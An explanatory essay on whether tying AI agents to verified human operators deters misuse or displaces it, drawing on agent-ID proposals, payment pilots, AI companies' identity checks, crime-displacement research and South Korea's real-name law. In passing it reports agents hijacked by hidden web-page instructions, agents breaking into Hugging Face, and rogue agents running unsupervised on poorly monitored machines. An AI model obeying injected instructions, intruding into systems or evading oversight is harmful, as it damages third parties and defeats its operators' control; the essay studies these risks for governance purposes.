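# Does tying AI agents to verified humans deter misuse or move it elsewhere?

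## What it means to tie an agent to a verified human

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts and directs it. Governments, AI companies and payment networks are proposing or introducing verified-operator requirements, which allow an agent to use a service only if somebody has checked its operator's identity and can trace the agent back to that operator. Supporters expect these rules to reduce fraud, spam and break-ins by agents, while sceptics expect much of the harm to continue under borrowed names, or through services, models and countries that do not check.

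The idea comes from banking. Know your customer (KYC) is the duty of a business to establish who its customers are before serving them. Ayers, in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, traces it to the 1970s and 1980s, when finance became international and accountability lagged behind. Know your agent (KYA) adds checks on which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission. Ayers, who runs the identity-check company Socure, has a commercial interest in arguing that KYA fails without strong KYC. The argument is probably still correct, since an agent's credential can be no more reliable than the human or corporate identity it points to.

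### Why harm by an agent is hard to trace

More than half of internet traffic is now non-human, according to a July 2026 count by the infrastructure company Cloudflare (cited in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026), and requests from AI agents have risen more than 1,700%. Much of this traffic is unlabelled. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) notes that some agents run in cloud browsers and can sign their requests, while others work inside the user's own browser or phone. When an agent works in the user's browser, a website may receive the same cookies, account name and device signals as if the user were clicking. A valid login is then evidence that somebody controls the account, but not that a human clicked the button.

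The usual identifiers, which *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reviews, do not stay with an agent from one service to another either. An API token, the code that lets a program use a service, typically identifies a user or device only to that service. If the service revokes it, the agent can misbehave somewhere else, and nobody can tell that it is the same agent. A program can also announce the name of the AI system behind it, but any attacker can copy the name. An agent also has no body to tie an identity to. Human logins rely on something a person is, has or knows, as *AI Identity* (2026) puts it, and they belong to one individual who persists and is hard to clone, but operators can copy an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system that works for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and agents that exist for 20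 years.

Chan and colleagues use the example of a phone scam to show how tracing would work. A user starts an agent to make fraudulent calls. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly at several AI companies, and each one calls victims through a telephone service. If every sub-agent carries an ID that links to the agent that created it, police can start from one victim's call record, go to the AI company (with a warrant if necessary) and trace the links back to the user. Without IDs, police could still try to follow internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time. They also concede that the scammer could choose an AI company that issues no IDs, or run the agents on a private machine. To address this, they propose that the telephone service should require an ID before it connects an agent.

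In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the trail eventually led back to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues worry that in a future case the operator might cover its tracks, or an agent with no operator might run itself on poorly monitored machines, leaving victims with nobody to pursue. When the operator is known, the law can often hold it responsible. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recounts one such case, in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer, and a tribunal held the airline responsible.

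### Four proofs that often run together

"Tying an agent to a human" can mean proving any of four things, and a system that proves one may prove none of the others.

Tying an agent to a verified human can mean proving only that a person exists behind the account. A personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, does this without revealing who the person is. The credential makes it harder for one party to pose as a thousand people, but the police can't use it to identify the holder.

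Checks that use passports and selfies establish which person someone is, including facts such as nationality as well as the name. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality in time, so it suspended both models for everyone, The Free Press Journal reported. Anthropic restored access about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls, according to Fortune (2026).

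Neither of these shows that the person authorised this particular agent. South and colleagues call the missing piece authenticated delegation, which lets a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted permission for specific actions. A passport scan on file at an AI company does not let a shop dealing with the agent verify any of this.

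The last question is whether the agent stayed within its permission. An agent with a verified operator and a valid authorisation can still do something the operator never wanted, for instance because hidden instructions on a web page hijacked it. South and colleagues do not trust plain-language limits here, since "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts. They would rather have ordinary software restrict which files, accounts and websites an agent can reach, so that the limits hold even if the agent is tricked. Establishing afterwards what happened requires a log that nobody has altered.

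Deterrence depends mostly on knowing which person is responsible and being able to show that the agent was theirs. Restricting what an agent can access limits the damage it can do, whether or not that person is identified.

### One purchase from end to end

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a printer for no more than $200. South and colleagues would build the chain from OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols used to let people sign in to one website with an account at another.

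The customer first signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which holds the customer's name or a substitute for it. The scheme works with an ordinary email account as well as with a government-checked identity, so how reliably it ties an agent to a real person depends on what the provider checked at sign-up.

The provider then issues an ID token that represents the customer. The customer registers the agent, which gets its own token describing it. Next, the customer signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two by a digital fingerprint, states what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and can include a way to cancel it. The agent takes these tokens to the shop. It needs no card number, and South and colleagues advise against pasting one into its instructions, because the customer would then depend on the agent never making a mistake or falling for an attack.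 The selling service should hold the card instead, under a spending limit.

Loosemore proposes that the shop check whether the operator's digital signature is genuine, whether the permission covers this exact action and is still in force, and whether the purchase meets the shop's own rules, such as a cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer. The shop will have a name for the delivery, but nobody will have verified it. In the design that Hadfield and colleagues describe, the shop sees only a code, called a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which works like a car's number plate. A registry holds the name behind the code and can release it if the agent causes harm.

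Payments add another link between an agent and a person. Google's Agent Payments Protocol turns the customer's consent into a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant authenticate the agent, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). The customer's bank also has the customer's name on record from its own know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

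The remaining record is split among several parties. The shop has an order and a code or token, the customer has a receipt, the payment firm has a mandate, and the identity provider has a name and a history of sign-ins. To trace a bad purchase to a person, an investigator has to connect these records. The identity provider can do much of this alone because it sees which services the agent visits, and South and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of their own scheme. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for China's national agent-identity layer that deliberately divides this knowledge. The Ministry of Public Security can link a reference code to a true identity, and a second body can link the same code to an agent, so identifying the operator requires both.

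### What exists in late 2026

The parts of this chain exist separately. AI companies check the identity of some account holders, payment firms are testing whether an agent has authority to pay, and general agent IDs are still mostly proposals.

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. A spokesperson said the checks applied to "a small number of cases" where activity suggested fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* now lists broader triggers: access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks", and other safety and compliance measures, all for "a few use cases". A business must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them, for example to decide an appeal, and says it shares identity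 data only with its fraud-prevention partners or when the law requires it. So when a verified user's agent visits a website, the website's operator learns nothing from the check.

A customer who asks for looser safeguards can also trigger a check. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals apply to have the safeguards against hacking loosened. Individuals show ID and can reach only the lowest of three tiers, which covers defensive work such as malware analysis. Organisations can apply for tiers that allow attack tools and authorised break-ins, and Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest tier together with the US government. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse.

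OpenAI started with developers. In April 2025 it introduced checks on organisations that use its models through the API, the interface for other software, because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules, as Biometric Update reported. At that time, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. The stricter current terms, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, let an individual verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access if they attempt more. OpenAI requires verification for certain products, features, models or programmes, and may check the business, the person or both. Advertisers need only the business check. OpenAI occasionally asks ordinary users for government ID to confirm that they are eligible to use the service and, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, allows no exceptions.

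OpenAI's counterpart for security work is Daybreak. According to OpenAI, individual applicants need a paid plan and a physical security key before they can take the identity check. Approved users get fewer refusals on some models, but the more powerful tier is open only to organisations. Members may not resell or pass on their access.

At both companies, a user who arouses no suspicion and seeks no restricted feature may never have to show a document. A user who fails a check for extra access can usually still use the ordinary models. This is a reasonable way to spare innocent people a nuisance, but it means the checks protect particular capabilities and don't apply to most agent use.

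Payment firms are working more on verifying what an agent is authorized to do than on naming the person behind it. In a live pilot by Visa and the payment-software companies BILL and Billtrust, an agent starts the payment of an approved invoice, Billtrust authenticates the agent through Visa's protocol, and BILL completes the payment. Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, has tested an agent from the Korean card company Hyundai Card that manages euros in a Frankfurt account. Kinexys verifies the agent's identity and authority and compares each currency request with a mandate signed by Hyundai Card. Kinexys's own agent then executes the trade, refuses it or passes it to a human. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, judges that both pilots are far from having agents choose suppliers and negotiate terms on their own. Both also involve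 known companies with contracts between them, which is about the easiest setting for tracing an operator.

There are proposals for everything else. Chan and colleagues suggest a unique ID for each running instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session, accompanied by facts about the instance such as past incidents. They would attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high. The US standards agency NIST has begun work on identity and authorization for agents. Meanwhile, vendors issue agent identifiers in their own formats, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026).

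### The case for verification as seven premises

The claim that a verified-operator requirement reduces harm, on balance and at an acceptable price, depends on seven premises.

1. People who can be named behave better. An operator who knows that a name is on file must hold back from at least some harm. Otherwise the file is useful only for clearing up afterwards.
2. Gatekeepers really check. A gatekeeper is the bank, platform, registry or AI company that has to carry out the identity check, and it does so on people whose business it wants.
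3. Identities cannot be had in bulk. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, by Anthropic's own figures, and that is a count of accounts, with no telling how many people stood behind them. Verification has to make the second account much harder to get than the first.
4. The person verified is the person in control. Chan and colleagues note that people could lend IDs, and a market in verified AI accounts would serve the same purpose. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concedes that checking a person once, and not again for each new agent, makes it easier to use a front man.
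5. Those refused cannot do the same harm by another route. The alternatives include a laxer service, another country, and an open-weight model, whose files anybody can download and run without the developer's service.
6. A name leads to a sanction even when agents act at scale. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to the operator and do something about it, possibly across borders and for thousands of small offences at a time.
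7. The gain is worth the cost. Every honest operator bears the delay, the wrongful refusals and the loss of privacy.

These can fail separately, with different results. If refused operators move to an unchecked service, the bank or AI company that checks may be safer while the public is no better off. If criminals use other people's identities, the requirement can do harm, because the trail then leads to an innocent person. Chan and colleagues raise this danger for IDs that an attacker can copy, and note that the accused may lack the money or expertise to show that the system was wrong.

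Supporters include identity firms such as Socure, and Anthropic, which holds that responsibility "starts with knowing who is using it". The Brussels think tank CEPS argues in *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026) that no rule for agents can be reliable until someone can attribute their actions. Critics include a developer on OpenAI's forum, who objected in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* to handing over biometric data that could leak if a verification partner goes bankrupt or gets hacked. Gizmodo described a wider fear that companies under government pressure will make people prove who they are before using vital online tools. Several of the researchers who designed agent IDs are also cautious. Hadfield and colleagues consider know-your-customer checks across the whole economy onerous and hard to apply evenly, and think rogue agents shut out of banks may turn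 to cryptocurrency. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, in which agents without an ID can still use services.

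## How to tell deterrence from displacement

A platform that starts checking operators may then record fewer harmful incidents for several reasons. Some operators may have held back because they expected punishment, which is deterrence. Others may have failed the check and given up without fearing punishment, which is obstruction. Others may have taken their agents to a service that does not check, which is displacement, and the public may gain little from it. Harm may also decrease on services that the rule does not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Criminologists have argued for decades about how to separate these effects, mostly using data on burglary and police patrols.

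### The arithmetic of deterrence

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) set out the economic model behind most later work. In this model, a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort elsewhere. For someone indifferent to risk, the expected sanction is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity.

Suppose an operator's agent could earn 400 dollars more from a refund scam on a shopping platform than from honest work. With a 2% chance of a 5,000-dollar penalty, the expected penalty is 100 dollars, so the scam is more profitable. If an identity check raises the chance to 10%, the expected penalty rises to 500 dollars and honest work becomes more profitable.

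However, the operator could also move the scam elsewhere instead of turning to honest work. Becker notes that the number of offences of one kind also depends on the odds and punishments attached to competing offences. Suppose a second platform does not check, and the scam would earn 350 dollars there at the old 2% risk. It would still be worth 250 dollars after the expected sanction, so the operator would move unless moving cost more than that. The same calculation can therefore predict either deterrence or displacement, depending on the cost of moving.

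In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews decades of research and concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment. This contradicts the arithmetic above, which implies that doubling the penalty works as well as doubling the chance of punishment and is usually cheaper. Much longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed when teenagers turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties. By contrast, a high chance of a short jail term persuaded people to pay overdue fines. One explanation is that an arrest damages a person's standing with family, friends and employers, whatever a court does later. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment behind certainty but ahead of severity, but Nagin thinks researchers have studied it little and that its effect is unclear for penalties other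 than fines.

This should favour verification, since a name on file ought to make it easier to catch an operator, although the certainty of punishment depends on several steps between the harmful act and the sanction. But according to Nagin's review, police deter mainly by being visibly present before anything happens, and better investigation afterwards probably does little to raise the risk of arrest. A name on file mostly helps with investigation. Nagin also notes that when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Most of the harm people expect from agents is closer to fraud than to robbery. Still, an identity record could give investigators a suspect in cases where they now have none, so these results don't rule out a deterrent effect.

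### Where displaced harm can go

Ratcliffe and Breen's *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* lists five ways offenders can respond to a blocked opportunity. They can change the place, the time, the target, the method or the type of offence. Criminologists often add a sixth kind of displacement, in which a different offender takes the opportunity.

| What changes | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|
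| Place | An operator moves a fake shop from a marketplace that checks sellers to one that does not. |
| Time | A spammer sends a whole campaign in the weeks before the checks begin. |
| Target | A scam agent stops contacting customers of a bank that rejects unidentified agents and contacts another bank's customers. |
| Method | An operator who cannot register an agent runs it through an ordinary browser login, where it looks like a person. |
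| Offence | An operator gives up refund fraud and uses the same agent for blackmail. |
| Offender | A platform bans a seller of fake reviews, and a rival with a clean record takes over the customers. |

A platform may still catch the disguised agent, because the agent is still on the platform. But the fake shop drops out of the platform's statistics, so it looks just like a harm that the rule prevented.

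Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* gives two explanations for the opposite of displacement. Offenders may be unsure how far the new risk extends, or they may overestimate how much a crime's rewards have fallen relative to the effort. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, reports that extra protection for some houses on the Kirkholt housing estate reduced burglary across the whole estate. An equivalent for agents would be an operator who loses an account at one AI company and avoids a second because they wrongly believe the two share records.

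### What the crime studies found

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that make a particular offence harder, riskier or less rewarding. Of more than 570 separate checks in those evaluations, 26% found displacement and 27% found diffusion. In the 13 studies that allowed an estimate of overall effect, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the local gain.

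The often-cited overall balance between displacement and its opposite, diffusion, comes from geography, which matters least on the internet, so these figures are less reassuring for online rules. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks them down by kind. Evaluators looking at nearby places found diffusion in 37% of checks and displacement in 23%. Displacement was more common than diffusion for each of the other kinds (time, target, method and offence), which together showed displacement in 28% of 300 checks and diffusion in 17%. These percentages count how often evaluators saw an effect and don't measure its size.

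Later reviews of policing are mostly favourable. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covered 78 tests of concentrating police on small high-crime areas, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions in crime. Benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding streets than crime was to move there. Braga and Weisburd (2020) see little remaining disagreement that the method works, although its average effect is small by the usual statistical standard. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) identified 43 studies, none of them randomised, and concluded that displacement also appears to be uncommon when the intervention covers a larger area.

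A very large trial in Bogotá had a different result. In *Place-based interventions at scale* (2019), Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to assign 1,919 street segments at random to extra policing, better municipal services such as lighting, both, or neither. Police nearly doubled their patrol time on 756 segments for eight months. The measures prevented roughly 100 reported crimes on the treated streets. But with nearby streets included, the best estimate was that crime across the city rose by about 800 crimes, or 2%, although the margin of error includes zero.

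The trial's results also differed by type of crime. Across treated and nearby streets combined, property crimes rose by about 990 and violent crimes fell by about 177. Neither change is statistically significant, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who plans a crime goes elsewhere, while someone who acts in anger may calm down.

They also explain why earlier studies might have missed this. The typical study of hot-spot policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some studies looked for displaced crime only one or two blocks away. A small increase on each of many streets is easy to miss and can still cancel the gain. Braga and colleagues knew of the Bogotá results and still found that diffusion was more likely than displacement overall, so the dispute is not settled for hot-spot policing either.

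### Why online services differ from streets

Offenders often stay put because moving takes effort. *The Evidence on Displacement* notes that offenders know only a limited number of places and methods, need time to learn new ones, and may find that rivals already control the alternatives. Online, much of this effort disappears. An operator can have an agent look for services that don't require identification, and can often switch the agent to another company's AI model by changing a few settings. People who use agents for organised fraud are career criminals or offend for money, and the guide says such offenders are likely to move more readily than casual ones.

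Diffusion is probably weaker online too. It relies partly on offenders not knowing where a rule applies, and an agent can easily find out by trying to register at a hundred services. But operators may not know whether companies share information about banned users, and that uncertainty could still discourage some of them.

An operator can't easily move some things, however, and the most important is a supply of victims. In a review of 33 displacement studies that Ratcliffe and Breen cite, Eck concluded that measures aimed at unique situations displace less crime than measures aimed at general ones. A marketplace with millions of buyers is hard to replace, whereas several companies may sell a model that can write a convincing message. This is a reason to expect a check at the marketplace, or at the telephone service in the scam that Chan and colleagues describe, to displace less misuse than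 a check at one AI company.

The closest precedent in the Center's guide is from Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud and evaluators found no sign that offenders had switched to other crimes. That is encouraging, but AI agents can try other targets much faster than a cheque fraudster could. The guide also warns that researchers may miss displacement when offenders move to a jurisdiction that supplies no data, or switch to an offence that is hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

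For professional fraud, the Bogotá result on property crime is probably a better guide than the average finding of the older reviews. The reviews may apply better to impulsive misuse, because someone who wants an agent to harass a former partner tonight may drop the idea before finding a service that allows it.

### Measuring the net effect

Bowers and Johnson (2003) devised a measure called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) while studying 21 burglary-prevention schemes in northern England. It compares harm in three areas. *A* is the number of incidents in the target area, where the measure applies. *B* is the number in a buffer area, the likeliest destination for displaced crime. *C* is the number in a control area that the measure should not affect. The subscript 0 marks the period before the measure and 1 the period during or after it. As Ratcliffe and Breen give it, the formula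 is:

$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}$$

Dividing by *C* removes changes that affect every area, such as a general rise in crime. The denominator measures success in the target area, and is negative if harm there fell relative to the control. The numerator measures the change in the buffer, and is positive if harm there rose relative to the control.

A quotient between 0 and −1 therefore means that some harm moved, but less than the local reduction. At −1 displacement cancels the gain, and below −1 the measure has done more harm than good. A positive quotient normally indicates diffusion, and above 1 the benefit in the buffer exceeds the benefit in the target area. But if harm rises in both areas relative to the control, the quotient is also positive, because it divides one positive number by another, and a failed measure looks like a success. Ratcliffe and Breen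 avoid this mistake by reporting the numerator and denominator separately.

In an invented example, a platform would have 1,000 harmful incidents involving agents each month without a rule, and the unchecked services that its operators might use instead would have 2,000. With the rule, the platform has 400 and the unchecked services have 2,350. Incidents on the platform fall by 600, but 350 of those move elsewhere, so the total falls by 250. If the control count stays flat, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) is 350 divided by −600, or about −0.58. The "total net effect" formula in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* also gives a net reduction of 250.

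The platform could truthfully announce that its harmful incidents had fallen by 60%. Across all the services, incidents fell from 3,000 to 2,750, or about 8%.

Even this assumes that an incident does the same harm wherever it happens. Suppose a displaced incident does 1.5 times as much harm, because nobody monitors the unchecked service and scams there run for longer. The 350 displaced incidents then do as much harm as 525 ordinary ones, and subtracting 525 from 600 leaves a gain equivalent to only 75 incidents. The gain disappears when a displaced incident does about 1.7 times as much harm (600 ÷ 350).

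The multiplier can also be below one. If operators have to use weaker tools after moving, and each displaced incident does half the usual harm, the gain grows to the equivalent of 425 incidents. The displacement quotient can't distinguish these cases because it only counts incidents. An evaluator would also need to know how much harm each incident did, such as the average victim's financial loss.

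### The data a fair test needs

The invented case started from what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. A platform has only its counts from before and after. Suppose agent use is growing quickly, so that harm would have risen by 25% everywhere between the two counts:

| Incidents a month | Before the rule | Expected without the rule | Observed with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
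| Checked platform | 800 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Unchecked services | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,350 |
| Unaffected comparison services | 400 | 500 | 500 |

The platform's own count falls by 400, which understates the local effect of 600. Adding the unchecked services without allowing for growth is more misleading. Total incidents on the platform and the unchecked services rise from 2,400 to 2,750, so the rule appears to have caused 350 incidents when it prevented 250. Incidents on the unaffected services grew by 25%, and putting those services' figures into the formulas gives the correct net fall of 250 and the same quotient of −0.58.

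The error can also go the other way. A company may introduce checks after an unusually bad month, when the next month would probably have been better even without them. If it also hires more reviewers at the same time, recorded incidents can rise while actual harm falls.

Services that receive displaced harm make a poor control. In the invented case, harm on the unchecked services is 17.5% higher than it would have been without the rule. An evaluator who mistook this increase for the normal trend would expect 1,175 incidents on the checked platform and credit the rule with preventing 775. In Bogotá, Blattman and colleagues dealt with the same problem by grouping control streets by their distance from the extra patrols. They tested the nearer streets for displaced crime and used unaffected streets as the comparison.

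Displacement online can't be measured by distance, so an evaluator has to name the likely destinations before seeing the results. These are services that give access to the same capability or the same victims without the check. Ratcliffe and Breen warn that too large a buffer (the surrounding area searched for displaced crime) includes crime unrelated to displacement, while too small a buffer can miss harm that moved further away. Country figures can help when a rule applies in only one country, as Taiwan's identity rule for advertisers does.

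The best test would introduce the check in stages, in random order across groups of users. Comparing misuse by existing customers who pass the check and stay with misuse by similar customers who have not yet faced it would help to isolate deterrence, because the check has not shut out either group. A fall in harmful new accounts would be harder to interpret, since it could just as easily come from the check blocking people as from their fear of being identified.

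Incident counts from platforms will still miss agents that run on private machines. Banks' fraud records and surveys of victims can capture some of the harm these agents cause, whichever service or model the operator used. Similarly, the Bogotá team surveyed about 24,000 residents because many crimes are never reported to the police.

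## Do people behave better when they can be named? Evidence from real-name rules

The case for verification starts from the premise that operators will refrain from at least some harm if their names are on file. Most of the evidence comes from online comments. From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required people to verify their identity before commenting on its biggest websites, and researchers could compare comments from before and after.

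### South Korea's identity law

South Korea first required real names on election forums, where only verified users could post from 2005. Around the same time, anonymous posters exposed and viciously attacked several individuals. Many Koreans also blamed malicious comments for a series of celebrity suicides, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012). The National Assembly passed a wider real-name law in January 2007, which took effect that July.

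The Constitutional Court of Korea, in *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2012), describes how the law worked. At first it covered portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000, a total of 35 websites. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every type of site, which raised the total to 153. Most sites paid a credit-rating agency to check each commenter's name and resident registration number. Commenters could still post under a nickname, but the site had to keep their identity data until six months after a post came down. The law was meant to deter misuse by making users write more carefully, knowing that the police or a victim could find them.

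Early results were discouraging. The government had asked the two leading portals, Naver and Daum, to start applying the real-name rule on 1 July. In *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System*, Kim (2007) reported that after the Taliban kidnapped 23 Koreans in Afghanistan later that month, users flooded Korean portals with posts calling for the hostages' deaths. The most quoted figure, that the law reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%, comes from a study by the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, but Poynter (2012) has it second-hand from the news site TechCrunch.

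In August 2012 the Court unanimously struck down the law. It held that the police could usually trace an offender through an internet address, and that an offender who used another person's name and registration number would get past the identity check anyway. It also found that the law treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers, discouraged lawful criticism, and shut out foreigners who had no registration number. It saw little benefit to outweigh these harms, since the regulator's own research had found no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. According to The Korea Times (2011), the regulator had already promised a review after hackers stole the personal data of millions of Koreans.

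The judges also described Korean users escaping to overseas websites that did not check identities, and to social networks, which the regulator had exempted as private spaces. YouTube avoided the rule in 2009 by turning off uploads for its "Korea" country setting, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023). The Court gave no count of the users who left, so the ruling is good evidence that people moved but does not show how much abuse moved with them.

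The Court has since decided two narrower cases, with opposite results. In *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), it struck down identity checks for political comments on news sites during campaigns, a rule it had upheld in 2015. The majority objected that the rule rested on an abstract possibility that unlawful posts would decline. Three dissenting justices replied that commenters remained anonymous to the public, since readers saw only a mark of verification, and that the rule would merely remind commenters of the risk of breaking the law.

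In 2022 the Court upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions. Five justices found the checks constitutional and four did not, two short of the six votes needed to strike down a law, as Choi explains in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The five thought checking identities first would protect these boards better than deleting posts or punishing offenders afterwards. In 2012 the Court had thought such remedies were enough. The disagreement is mostly about how much responsibility a public forum requires, and neither later ruling adds much evidence about how commenters behave.

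### What happened to the comments

*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) examined more than two million posts from the political forum of a major Korean portal, where people wrote under nicknames. Cho and Kim searched the posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions, and compared the 60 days before the real-name law with the 60 days after. They used the same season in 2006 as a control.

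The share of posts with swear words fell from 5.2% to 3.7% after the law, a drop of more than a quarter. In the 2006 comparison, it rose from 6.0% to 6.7%. This drop, set against the 2006 rise, is a much better result for the law than the regulator's 0.9%.

The fall was proportionally largest among the people who posted most:

| Posts per person per month | Share with swear words, 60 days before | 60 days after | Relative change |
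|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 16.1% | −16% |
| 4 to 10 | 13.4% | 9.5% | −29% |
| More than 15 | 2.1% | 1.0% | −51% |

The heaviest posters swore least often, but they wrote most of the posts and accounted for more than half of the total reduction. A companion study, *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (Cho 2013), also found the greatest effect among heavy users.

The share of posts with swear words was still lower over six months, but the number of such posts rose from about 1,000 a month to 1,350 because total posting more than doubled. Cho and Kim attribute changes in posting volume mainly to political events. Whether harm fell depends on whether a victim cares about the share of abusive posts or the number.

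The people writing also changed, so Cho and Kim followed 199 users who had sworn in the month before the law. In the month after it, 32% of them swore again, compared with 30% of 378 similar users in 2006. So the law had no visible effect on people who were already swearing, and some of the overall improvement may have come from different people joining the discussion. Cho and Kim also ran a regression that seems to show light users improving and heavy users getting worse, but it compares each group after the law with the average of all groups in 2006. People who post more have more chances to swear again, which could produce this pattern even if the law had no effect.

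Finally, most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up, and existing members did not have to do anything new when the law took effect. For many commenters, the law probably raised awareness that they could be traced more than it made them easier to trace. The study may therefore understate the effect of losing real anonymity, and part of what it measured may be a temporary effect of publicity about the law.

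Later evidence is consistent with the effect fading, though it also has problems. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, studied the two weeks before the general election of April 2012, when the law was nearing its end and many news sites had stopped enforcing it. They analyzed 13,219 political comments by 5,753 people on 26 sites, five of which still verified identities. Software marked a comment as abusive if it contained any of 651 swear words and insults.

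On the sites that verified identities, 18.1% of comments were abusive, compared with 11.5% on the others, which is the opposite of what the law intended. The gap was small among people who wrote one to three comments (15.4% against 12.6%) and large among those who wrote ten or more (18.5% against 7.2%), although the latter comparison involves only 165 people.

Cho and Kwon suggest that the trouble of verification drove away casual commenters and left highly opinionated ones, who then egged each other on. Heavy commenters did write 48% of the comments on the verifying sites and only 21% elsewhere. But this difference explains little by itself, because the verifying sites would still have had an abuse rate of about 17% with the same mix of light, moderate and heavy commenters as the others. The commenters or the sites must have differed in some other way. Each site chose whether to keep checking,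 and Cho and Kwon could match commenters only on how much they wrote and how they logged in. Their result is therefore weak evidence that verification increases abuse, though it is better evidence that five years of verification had not made these sites civil.

Researchers also disagree about whether the law silenced people. In *인터넷 실명제* (손 and 정, 2019), a published debate, the opponent of the real-name system cites a Korean study in which the number of people posting fell to about a third of its earlier level. According to Cho and Kim, that study used a small sample and covered only the ten days before and after the change. On the forum Cho and Kim studied, the number of participants barely changed over 60 days, while posts fell by about a tenth.

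### How a small average can hide a real effect

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 abusive comments a month. People with a job or reputation to protect write 100 of them, and people who think their anger is justified write the other 900. If a real-name law halves abuse by the first group and doesn't affect the second, the total falls by 5%. For the total to fall by only 0.9%, the first group would have to be writing 18 of the 1,000 comments, or some people in the second group would have to become more abusive.

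A small average effect is therefore consistent with either strong deterrence of a few people or no deterrence at all. Anyone who defends a rule by saying it deterred a few people needs separate evidence about that group. Cho and Kim's results by posting frequency are evidence of this kind, though their follow-up of individual users gives them little support.

The regulator's figure is also hard to interpret because Poynter gives no baseline, and "0.9%" could mean percentage points. If malicious comments made up about 5% of the total, as swearing did on Cho and Kim's forum, a fall of 0.9 percentage points would remove nearly a fifth of them.

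For AI agents, it matters a lot which operators a rule deters. A rule that deters people who send a few unwanted messages, but not those who run large frauds, could considerably reduce the number of incidents without preventing most of the financial loss.

### Traceable, visible or known

People can be "named" in several senses, and the Korean law changed only one of them. It made commenters traceable, meaning the website or the police could identify them but readers could not. People are visible when readers see their real name or a profile that leads to it. They have a reputation when readers can recognise their account over time and see how they have behaved, even if nobody knows who they are.

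Cho and Kwon could compare traceability with visibility because all 26 sites let commenters log in with a social media account, which displayed their profile picture beside the comment and linked to their page. Of the comments posted this way, 10.7% were abusive, compared with 17.0% of the rest. The difference was clearest among people who wrote four to nine comments and absent among those who wrote one to three. However, people chose how to log in, and those who intended to post abuse may have avoided using an account that showed who they were.

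The Los Angeles Times had a similar experience. An editor there told Poynter that discussion was far better on its blogs, where people commented through Facebook, than under its news articles, where they could use pseudonyms and posted racist comments and threats. But blogs and news articles may simply attract different readers.

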